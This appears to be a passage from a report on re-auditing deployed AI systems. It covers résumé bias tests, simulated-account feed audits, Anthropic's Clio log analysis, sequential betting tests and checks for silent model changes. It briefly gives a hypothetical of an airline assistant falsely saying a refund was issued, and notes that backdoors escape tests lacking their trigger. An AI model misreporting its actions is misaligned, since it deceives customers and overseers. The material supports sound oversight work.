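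The fixed pairs and prompt make these results comparable across models, much as Facchini's repeated start-up pitches did. But only one model dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. Gao and colleagues also tested the models in isolation, whereas an employer's auditor would need to send the pairs through the whole hiring process, including the recruiters.

Writing matched résumés by hand takes too long to repeat whenever a company retrains its software. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to write them. The models first write résumés with no sign of the applicant's identity, then in a separate step add a single signal, such as age or disability, without changing the qualifications. If a language model also ranks the résumés, it should come from a different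 model family than the one that writes them, since a model may rank writing in its own style higher. The set includes unqualified candidates to check whether the software wrongly promotes them.

An illustration of the method used 100 invented candidates, five jobs and nine measures of fairness. Changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within tolerance for every demographic signal. The measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how good the ranking was gave borderline results. One of these results was for the neutral résumés, which carried no demographic signal, so it cannot be a sign of discrimination.

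Most of the team work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, and the example demonstrates a procedure rather than the fairness of a product in use. It also shows why an auditor should choose the measures before seeing the results. Otherwise, an auditor who wanted the system to pass could probably find a measure among the nine that it passed.

### Probes: simulated accounts

A social media feed depends on what the user has done before, so auditors learn little from a single request. They either recruit real users, whose habits they cannot control, or run accounts themselves. Simple programs can operate these accounts but tend to behave rigidly and predictably.

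In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models run 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the US election of November 2024. They wrote 14 personas, each with its own political outlook and background, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Some accounts kept the persona's original profile, while others showed X a different age, gender or location. They gave the model the same instructions for every account of a persona, so a consistent difference between those accounts' feeds would come from the profile details X could see.

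Across more than 200,000 views of posts, X's recommended feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than its chronological one. Changing the profile had little effect on average, but as in Barcelona, an auditor who reported only the average would have missed effects in opposite directions for different personas. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance.

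*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI support for mental health, argues that simulated users are much better at revealing what an AI system would do than what a person would do. An auditor can use them to learn what X shows to a certain kind of account, but not how a real person would react.

Repeating such audits is difficult. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025) reran audits of how TikTok personalises its feed, more than three and a half years after the earliest of them. The work took about nine person-months. One original team's code had disappeared, and another's was incomplete. The original accounts had looked for videos of a sports event that was long over, and TikTok had changed its web pages and added more advertisements and live streams. TikTok also banned five of the new accounts during the audit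 and 15 afterwards.

Earlier audits had found that following a creator shaped the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video did. But when they requested TikTok's data on their accounts under European privacy law, it did not list most of the likes and follows, so TikTok may have ignored those actions. They also could not tell whether the difference came from a change in TikTok's algorithm or in its videos, because the earlier teams had not published the videos TikTok showed their accounts.

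The results also depended on how similarity was measured. By the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, feeds in most other countries were far less alike than feeds in the United States. When one shared hashtag was enough to count as a match, the difference was much smaller, with figures of about 65% for most other countries and 80–90% for the United States.

The researchers took two precautions that would help in any audit of this kind. They ran pairs of accounts that behaved identically, to measure how much feeds differ by chance, and they repeated some scenarios within a short time and got similar results. The differences from the earlier audits are therefore unlikely to be random variation, but they could come from changes in the method as well as in the platform.

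### Logs of conversations and actions

The auditor first samples conversations. A random sample shows how common a fault is. A sample of complaints reveals more faults per hour of reading, but its error rate does not apply to ordinary conversations, so the auditor should report the two samples' results separately. For a small but important group, such as passengers who write in Finnish, the auditor can sample extra conversations and then give them less weight in the overall figure.

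Reading the logs exposes human reviewers to private and sometimes distressing material. Automated classifiers can sort every conversation but make mistakes that nobody sees. A sensible arrangement is for a classifier to screen every conversation and for people to check the ones it flags, along with a random sample of the rest.

For an AI agent, the auditor also needs the log of its actions. The airline's assistant may write "I have issued your refund" when the payment failed, and only the refund tool's log would show the error.

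Classifiers look for problems that somebody has already described. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find others without having staff read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model describes each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
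4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Grouping conversations can expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them.

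Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying a language model judged it to be. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the comparison showed that the classifiers wrongly flagged advice on résumés and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats the language model's judgement as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

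Clio is less suited to tracking a known problem from round to round. It forms new groups from each sample, so two rounds may divide similar conversations differently. An auditor who wants to measure a trend needs a fixed list of categories. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio misses rare behaviour, cannot prove that something is absent and does not show what people did after the conversation. Their published results also exclude business customers, so an assistant like the airline's would not appear in them.

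Privacy protections limit what such a tool can find. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check so that a few authorised staff can trace misuse to an account. With the tool in its ordinary mode, an internal check of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. This is not a mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is hard to give for written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since studied how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

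Companies often cannot hand over the raw logs instead. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even without names, the times and details of an agent's activity could help someone identify its user.

### Searching for rare harm

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful. A classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations:

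- 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 99 of them
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them

That makes 10,098 alerts, of which only 99, or about 1%, are correct. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmless conversations are so common that even a low error rate on them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alert would need 168 hours to find the 99 correct ones.

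A second classifier can reduce false alerts. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, both classifiers would flag about 98 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, so about half of the remaining alerts would be right. In practice the mistakes often overlap. For example, a list of monsters' weapons may confuse both classifiers.

By the same arithmetic, the number of alerts is a poor measure for comparing rounds. If harmful conversations doubled to 200, alerts would rise from 10,098 to 10,196, or about 1%. If the classifier flagged 1.1% of harmless conversations, alerts would rise by about 10% with no change in harm. The auditor should therefore compare the cases that reviewers confirm, and keep the classifier and the reviewers' instructions the same.

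It is also hard to verify that the classifier catches 99% of harmful conversations. The one it missed is among nearly 990,000 that it did not flag, so reviewers would be very unlikely to find it in a random sample. They can add conversations they know to be harmful and count how many the classifier catches, but invented examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

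An auditor often needs to know what happened after a decision to judge whether it was right. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that for a system in use, this information may come late or not at all.

Suppose a company uses a hiring tool to choose 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the 100 do well in the job. The tool seems to be right 80% of the time, but nobody learns how the other 900 would have done. If only one in ten of them would have done well, the tool rejected more good applicants (90) than it selected (80). Comparing groups has the same weakness. If a tool applies a stricter standard to women than to men, the women it selects may outperform the men, but the results will not include the capable women it rejected.

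Even a large experiment does not remove this gap. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes one by Jabarian and Henkel that randomly assigned applicants to an interview with an AI voice system or a person. People made the final decisions, and the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more recruits who stayed at least a month. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two kinds of interview, but the company had productivity records for only some of the people it hired and none for those it rejected.

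One remedy is to let a small random share of rejected applicants through to the next stage. An extra interview costs little and gives some idea of whom the tool is rejecting. Random approval would be irresponsible where a wrong decision could do serious harm, such as approving a dangerous medical treatment.

Auditors can also write test cases with known answers. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) started from 14 job descriptions in India and generated a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. Other versions lacked a required qualification or had an extra one that the employer preferred. If a tool rejects a résumé that has all the required qualifications, the auditor knows this is a mistake without following anyone's career. The test shows only whether the tool follows the job description, which may itself list the wrong requirements.

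Late outcomes are easier to deal with, provided the auditor allows the same amount of time for them to arrive after each period. If passengers take up to 60 days to complain about a wrong answer, then in early April the airline will have received nearly all the complaints about January but few about late March, so March will look better than it was. The airline should compare months only once 60 days have passed since the end of each, and mark the figures for more recent months as provisional.

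Some passengers whom the assistant wrongly refuses never complain. The airline can find these cases by checking a random sample of refusals against the fare rules.

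## How can an auditor tell a real change from chance?

Two rounds of the same audit rarely give the same figure, even if the system has not changed. A statistical test helps the auditor judge whether a difference is too large to be due to chance. Such a test usually carries a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is tolerable for a single comparison, but the risk of at least one false alarm grows each time the auditor repeats the test.

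Suppose an auditor tests an unchanging system every week on fresh data, using a 5% significance level. Over a year, the auditor has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm, and will see 2.6 on average. If the audit covers four measures for each of five groups, that makes 1,040 tests a year and about 52 false alarms.

An auditor who adds each week's data to the old data and keeps testing the growing total will still get a false alarm eventually. False alarms build up more slowly than they would from testing each week's data separately, because successive totals overlap.

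### Corrections and control charts

The simplest remedy for repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 52 weekly tests then uses a threshold of about 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm during the year is at most 5%.

The corrected test misses more changes. If a weekly test at the 5% level would catch a certain change 80% of the time, the corrected test would catch it only 31% of the time. If the change lasts, the auditor can still catch it in a later week, but the average wait rises from just over one week to just over three. A change that lasts only one week will probably go unnoticed. To get back to 80%, the auditor would need about 2.2 times as much data each week.

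An auditor with no end date cannot divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. One solution is to halve the level for each test (2.5%, 1.25% and so on), which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% but leaves a level of only 0.005% for the tenth test. Another is to run each test at the full 5% and repeat it on fresh data whenever it raises an alarm. Two false alarms in a row occur in only 0.25% of weeks, which adds up to about a 12% chance over a year, but the two tests together detect the same change only 64% of the time.

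Factories have long used control charts for this problem. Suppose the airline's assistant normally grants half of all refund requests, and staff check 400 requests a week. Chance alone gives the share granted each week a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Staff set limits three standard deviations above and below the usual 50%, at 42.5% and 57.5%, and investigate any week outside them. If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, is about 370 weeks.

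Such a chart is slow to detect small changes. If the share rises to 52.5%, it takes about 44 weeks on average to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each week's excess over the usual figure, minus a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total becomes negative. With the same average run length between false alarms, it would detect this rise in about 10 weeks.

Both charts need a realistic estimate of normal variation. Holidays and strikes make weeks differ more than the sampling formula implies, so staff should set the limits from past weeks.

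### Betting that a system is unfair

A sequential test is a statistical test that an auditor can check after every new observation without pushing the false-alarm rate above its stated limit. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds one from imaginary bets, in which the auditor's winnings measure the evidence that a system is unfair.

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's software favours group A over group B. The auditor pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B, in order of arrival. Let A be 1 if the software approves the first applicant and 0 if not, and let B be the same for the second. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each pair:

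new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(A − B))

λ is the size of the bet, which the auditor must fix before seeing the pair's results. With λ = 0.2, wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if only the applicant from group A is approved, is multiplied by 0.8 if only the applicant from group B is approved, and stays the same if both get the same answer. The sequence of wealth values is called the wealth process.

If both groups have the same approval rate, multiplying by 1.2 and by 0.8 are equally likely. The average multiplier is then 1, and no choice of bets can raise the auditor's expected wealth above its starting value. Ville's inequality follows for a fair system:

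P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the threshold 1/α is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the auditor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20, and let p be the chance that this ever happens. Wealth is at least 20 in those cases and never negative in the others, so the expected final wealth is at least 20p. The expected final wealth cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 5%. This limit applies to the whole audit, however often the auditor checks.

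Now suppose the software approves 55% of group A and 45% of group B.

| Result of a pair | Probability | Wealth multiplied by | Change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for A only | 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% | 1.2 | +0.182 |
| Approval for B only | 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| Same answer for both | 49.5% | 1 | 0 |

Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the running product changes by an average of 0.3025 × 0.182 − 0.2025 × 0.223, or about 0.01, per pair. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so detection takes roughly 300 pairs on average. By chance, about one audit in ten would finish within 100 pairs, and one in ten would need more than 600.

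Detection also depends on the size of the bet. With λ = 0.05, it would take nearly 700 pairs. With λ = 0.5, wealth would tend to shrink even though the software favours group A, because the losses would outweigh the more frequent gains. The auditor does not know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each pair. A negative λ is a bet that the software favours group B. Badly chosen bets delay detection but do not raise the false-alarm rate.

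Being free to look at any time makes the bet less sensitive than a single test on the same number of pairs. An ordinary test of whether the software favours group A, carried out once after about 310 pairs, would catch this gap 80% of the time. The bet would have reached 20 by then in slightly under two-thirds of audits, but the auditor could continue betting, whereas the ordinary test allows only one look. With either method, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

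Chugg and colleagues compared a betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repeated testing, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level at each test mostly solved this, but detection was then slower than with the betting test. The betting test also stayed within its false-alarm limit on samples that did not represent the population, provided the auditor knew how likely each kind of person was to be sampled.

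An alarm shows that approval rates differ, but not why, because the pairs are not matched on income or credit history. The Barcelona hiring records have the same limitation.

### When the change comes late

An auditor who keeps the bet fixed loses wealth while the system is fair. If the software approves half of each group, a bet with λ = 0.2 changes log wealth by about −0.01 per pair on average, because a 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original amount. After 1,000 fair pairs, wealth has typically fallen to about 1/27,000. If the approval rates then change to 55% and 45%, the auditor must first win back those losses, so detection takes about 1,300 pairs after the change instead of 300.

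Chugg and colleagues use an adjustable bet that shrinks when the evidence is balanced, so it loses less. They prove that, up to constant factors, the expected delay between a change and its detection is no longer than if the gap had been there from the start. The proof requires the gap to persist, and if it closes again, the auditor may never detect it.

Change-detection methods instead restart the bet. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a betting version of the CUSUM chart, in which the auditor tops wealth up to 1 before the next bet if it has fallen below 1:

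new wealth = max(old wealth, 1) × (1 + λ(A − B))

Another version, named after Shiryaev and Roberts, adds 1 to the wealth before every bet. This is the same as starting a new bet at each pair and adding up the results.

Because the top-ups add money that the bets did not win, Ville's inequality no longer limits the lifetime risk of a false alarm, and one will eventually occur. The guarantee is now that the average run length, the mean number of pairs before a false alarm, is at least the threshold. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 pairs, so the auditor needs a much higher one.

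| Method | Threshold | Guarantee if the system stays fair | Pairs to detect a gap present from the start | Pairs to detect it after 1,000 fair pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet | 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | About 300 | About 1,300 |
| Restarted bet | 10,000 | At least 10,000 pairs before a false alarm, on average | About 920 | About 920 at most |

The single bet suits an auditor who wants to know whether a system has been unfair since launch, but the restarted bet is better for a system that may run fairly for years and then change.

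The auditor rarely knows how large a change will be, so it helps to run several bets of different sizes and average their wealth. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the average controls false alarms equally well.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate their method on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a rise in the team's average margin from −1 point or lower to above +1. They set the average run length, which is the expected number of games before a false alarm, to at least 1,000, or more than ten regular seasons. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

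### Is the service still returning the same model?

Auditors can also test whether the model itself has changed, which may be the first sign that an old audit no longer applies. They have to compare many earlier answers with many later ones, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary because of small rounding differences, which depend on which machine handles a request and which other requests it processes at the same time.

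*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model with a sample from the service. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match, and checks whether answers match less often between the two samples than within each one. An auditor can find out how large a difference chance could produce by repeatedly shuffling all the answers into two new groups and comparing those.

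With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save money. The test detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose parameters are public. Eleven returned answers that differed from those of the published models. At the 1% significance level the researchers used, chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one service. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this in their paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

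Hourly checks require a cheaper test. Some services return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token, and test whether the average log probabilities have changed. This method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

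For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). At zero temperature, the unchanged model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a slight change tends to make it return the same one every time. Such prompts are easy to find. The researchers sent short prompts three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer, which worked for 78% of 131 services.

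With three answers per check, an unchanged model gives the same token all three times on a quarter of its tied prompts. This happens on all of five independent tied prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so using several prompts greatly reduces false alarms.

The two papers use AUROC to measure how well each test tells changed models from unchanged ones.

| Test | What the service must return | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
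|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Repeated algebra quiz | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from the 2025 paper. The last comes from the 2026 paper, which used more models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in score between the two papers mean little. Chauvin's teams designed the benchmark and both of the cheaper methods.

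### Changes found in real services

The 2025 team tracked 189 services for more than four months, or about 375,000 hourly checks. Under a control chart's three-standard-deviation rule, chance alone could have produced about 500 alarms. The team instead required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations that was also large in absolute terms, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 services. Of the suspected changes, 34 involved models with published parameters, which users might expect to be stable.

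Nobody could check these 37 cases against a known list of changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. OpenAI's 19 services showed no change, but the tracking took place in 2025, so it has little bearing on the difference Facchini measured in GPT-4.1 between September 2025 and September 2026.

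The 2026 team checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per service per year. The earlier study found a rate of 0.9, but the two teams watched different services and used different alarm rules. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

Shadow APIs are unofficial services that claim to sell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to eight model configurations from three of these services. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

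Faults that affect only some requests are particularly hard to catch. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A fault that affects 16% of requests moves the average only 16% as far as the same fault would if it affected every request. The number of requests needed to detect a change is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so detection could take about 40 times as many requests.

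### Testing for a change in behaviour

A model can change without becoming more harmful. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) therefore apply the betting method to scores for a particular behaviour, such as how toxic each answer is. They send each prompt to the old and new models, score both answers, and bet on the difference. A small neural network learns how to bet from earlier prompts.

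In one study, researchers removed the safety training from three models in stages and tested whether they could detect the change. With up to 2,000 prompts, they detected almost 80% of cases even for the versions closest to the original, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect, and a clear difference in translation quality between two models took only about 100.

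The test needs answers from the old model, so an auditor should store plenty of them before the provider withdraws that model. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Collecting more answers will not help if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

### Correlated prompts

All these calculations can go wrong if the auditor counts the same evidence several times. Suppose the airline's auditor writes 20 questions about refunds and rewords each one 20 times, making 400 prompts. If the assistant misunderstands one question, it will probably get most of the rewordings of that question wrong too.

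When prompts come in clusters with correlated results, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so 400 prompts give about as much information as 60 independent ones. An auditor who skips this adjustment is more likely to mistake ordinary variation for a real change.

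Whether the auditor needs the correction depends on the claim. Repeated answers to the same 25 prompts are good evidence of whether a service has changed its answers to those prompts. To make a claim about refund questions in general, the auditor needs more questions, and collecting more answers to the old ones won't make up for having too few. Facchini's correction for repeated founder names dealt with the same problem.

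### When the grader changes

Auditors often use a language model to grade answers, and that model can change too. Random grading errors make a real change in the audited system harder to detect. A drift in how the grader scores answers is more dangerous because it can look like a change in the system.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's refund answers are wrong. The grader flags 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones, so the reported error rate is about 2.9%. After the provider updates the grader, it flags 3% of correct answers, and the reported rate rises to about 3.9% although the assistant has not changed. An auditor who assumed the grader was stable, and corrected for its mistakes using the old rates, would conclude that the assistant's true error rate had risen from 1% to about 2.1%.

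A larger sample would only make this mistaken conclusion look more certain, and a sequential test would not prevent it, because the grades really have changed. Richter and colleagues report that their test tolerates some noise in the scores, but this does not protect against drift.

The auditor can catch drift by running the grader in every round on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Reusing the same answers makes this check sensitive. Among 1,000 correct answers, the update above would change the grader's verdict on about ten from "correct" to "wrong". If none changed in the other direction, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since ten random changes all go the same way only about once in 500 times. If the auditor instead compared two fresh samples, each would need about 3,800 correct answers for an 80% chance of noticing the drift.

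### Detectable changes and important ones

With enough data, an auditor can detect differences that have no practical effect. An auditor can detect one step of fine-tuning from a single token, but that step may not change any of the airline assistant's decisions. Gao and colleagues measured the statistical distance between pairs of Llama services and found that it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how much their coding accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both services failed in different ways.

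One solution is to set a tolerance, the largest change the auditor is willing to ignore. In the lending example, the auditor could bet that the gap in approval rates exceeds 5 percentage points. Chugg and colleagues split the starting wealth between two bets, one for each direction, so a bet must grow fortyfold before the auditor raises an alarm. Detecting the 10-point gap would then take about 1,500 pairs instead of 300, because only the 5 points above the tolerance count as evidence. A 6-point gap would take far longer to detect.

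Choosing the tolerance is a judgement about harm, which statistics can only inform. Richter and colleagues based theirs on changes that users already accept. For toxicity, they measured how much a model's scores moved when they altered only its sampling settings. For translation, they used the difference between plain prompts and prompts that included examples. This gives a sensible scale, but variation that users accept in a chatbot may be unacceptable in a system that decides loans.

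An auditor who compares each update only with the previous one can miss gradual change. If each comparison allows a difference of up to 2 points, ten updates could move a system's score by 20 points without an alarm. Comparing every update with the version that passed the original audit prevents this, provided the auditor has kept that version's answers.

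## How often should a system be re-audited, and what should trigger it?

Nobody has established how often a deployed AI system needs a new audit. Rao and colleagues list this as an open question, along with what should trigger a re-evaluation and when evaluators can stop. The answer for each system depends on how often it changes, how soon somebody notices the changes, and what an audit costs.

### Calendars, triggers and constant checks

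Auditors can reassess a system on fixed dates or after a trigger, such as a model update or an incident, and automatic checks can run constantly. These three approaches catch different faults and differ in cost.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Any lasting change, even one that nobody noticed | Faults that come and go between audits | Audits of systems that have not changed |
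| Triggers | Known changes, soon after they happen | Changes that nobody reports | Staff to watch for triggers; an unpredictable workload |
| Constant checks | Faults a program can recognise, often within hours | Faults that take human judgement | False alarms; building and maintaining the checks |

Repeating the TikTok audits took about nine person-months, while hourly checks for a change of model can cost less than $3 a year. An organisation can therefore run cheap checks constantly and use them to decide when to start a labour-intensive audit. Audits on fixed dates can then catch changes that the checks missed.

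Triggers are only useful if the auditors can start quickly, because the system may otherwise change again before they begin. One participant in NIST's workshops said that an organisation can take months to approve a study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

### How long does an audit stay current?

A simple model, for illustration only, shows what different audit schedules achieve. Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of m a year, and each one makes the last audit out of date. Audits happen every T years and are instantaneous.

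The chance that nothing has changed by time t after an audit is e^(−mt). The average of this over the whole interval, from 0 to T, is the share of the time for which the last audit describes the current system:

(1 − e^(−mT)) / (mT)

With four changes a year and annual audits, mT is 4 and the share is (1 − 0.018) / 4, or about 25%.

| Changes a year | Annual audit | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
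|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 85% | 96% |
| 12 | 8% | 32% | 63% | 89% |

Extra audits bring diminishing returns. With four changes a year, moving from annual to quarterly audits takes three more audits and gains 38 percentage points. Moving from quarterly to monthly takes eight more and gains 22. To reach 90%, the auditor would need about 19 audits a year.

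A deployed system could plausibly change four times a year. Chauvin's two teams found 0.9 and 2.4 lasting changes per model service per year, and a deployer also changes its own instructions, documents and tools. At 2.4 changes a year, an annual audit would be current only 38% of the time, even if the deployer changed nothing.

Suppose the auditor starts a new audit whenever somebody reports a change, instead of following a calendar. If there are still four changes a year, the results depend heavily on how many of those changes people report.

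| Arrangement | Audits a year | Share of time current |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers, every change reported | 4 | 100% |
| Triggers, half the changes reported | 2 | 50% |
| Quarterly audits | 4 | 63% |
| Quarterly audits, plus triggers with half the changes reported | 6 | 82% |
| Six audits on evenly spaced dates | 6 | 73% |

Four audits are much more useful when triggered than when scheduled by calendar, provided reporting is reliable. Otherwise, the auditor needs both triggered and scheduled audits. Real audits take time, and if each one lasts two weeks, every share in this second table falls by about a seventh, so the share is 86% even with perfect reporting.

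The model gives every change equal weight, which makes old audits look less useful than they are. Many changes will not affect the property the auditor measured, and Facchini found that the direction of a bias can persist after the AI model changes. Changes may also come in bunches. If a provider makes three in one week and then none for months, results stay current longer than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore better for comparing audit schedules than for predicting when a particular result will go out of date.

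### Which events can serve as triggers?

Different people see different triggers first, and they often work for different organisations.

| Trigger | Who can see it | A sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a new, redirected or retired model | The provider; the deployer, if somebody reads the notices | Test the replacement before switching |
| Unannounced change in how the provider serves the model | The provider; the deployer only through its own tests | Rerun stored tests |
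| New tool, permission or source of data | The deployer | Update the threat model, then test what it affects |
| New group of users or new purpose | The deployer's staff; sometimes visible in logs | Check whether the old audit covered this use |
| Incident or complaint | Users and customer-service staff | Look for similar cases in the logs |
| Drift alarm | Whoever runs the monitoring | Repeat the check on fresh data |
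| Newly published attack | Anyone who follows security research | Try the attack on the system |

A trigger can also reach the wrong person. For example, the staff who maintain the software may receive notice that a model will be retired and treat it as routine maintenance. Facchini advises deployers to treat retirement notices, redirections and changes in a model's technical fingerprint as reasons for a new audit.

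A new purpose is the easiest trigger to miss, because nobody may have decided on it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. The human resources department still ranks job candidates by hand, but some of its staff use the assistant to summarise CVs, and others use it to compare candidates' skills. The assistant has started to influence hiring, although its software hasn't changed. An AI agent with access to the company's systems might take up such work without anyone assigning it.

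If only "major" updates trigger an audit, organisations can also avoid one by calling their updates minor. Workshop participants raised the related problem of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. A trigger based on an update's measured effect is harder to avoid by relabelling. For example, the airline could start an audit whenever the share of correct answers on a fixed, private set of questions moves by more than two percentage points.

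### What does the law require?

Current rules use all three arrangements, sometimes within one law. Most of these rules probably wouldn't cover the airline's refund assistant, but they would cover a tool that shortlists job applicants.

| Rule | Who must act | When to repeat the assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Providers of high-risk systems | After a substantial modification | High-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
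| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime, with no set interval | Monitoring is against the same requirements |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers of the riskiest models, if they have signed | Lighter evaluations at trigger points; review of the safety framework at least every 12 months | Voluntary; agreed in 2025 |
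| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Independent audit at least once a year; a risk assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on the risks | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Bias audit every year | Enforced since July 2023 |
| US change control plans for medical devices | Device makers that choose to submit one | No new application for changes that the approved plan covers | In use |

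Local Law 144, the simplest of these rules, shows the weakness of scheduling audits by date alone. An employer can comply even if the provider replaced the model the day after the audit. Galdón-Clavell adds that the law covers the automated tool but not the rest of the hiring process, so a change in how recruiters use the tool would not require a new audit either.

The AI Act instead ties reassessment to changes in the system. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer continues to use the system. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, mentions a new operating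 system or software architecture as changes that may affect compliance.

CERRE tests this definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Suppose the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. Other cases are much less clear:

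- The retailer applies the tool to all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.
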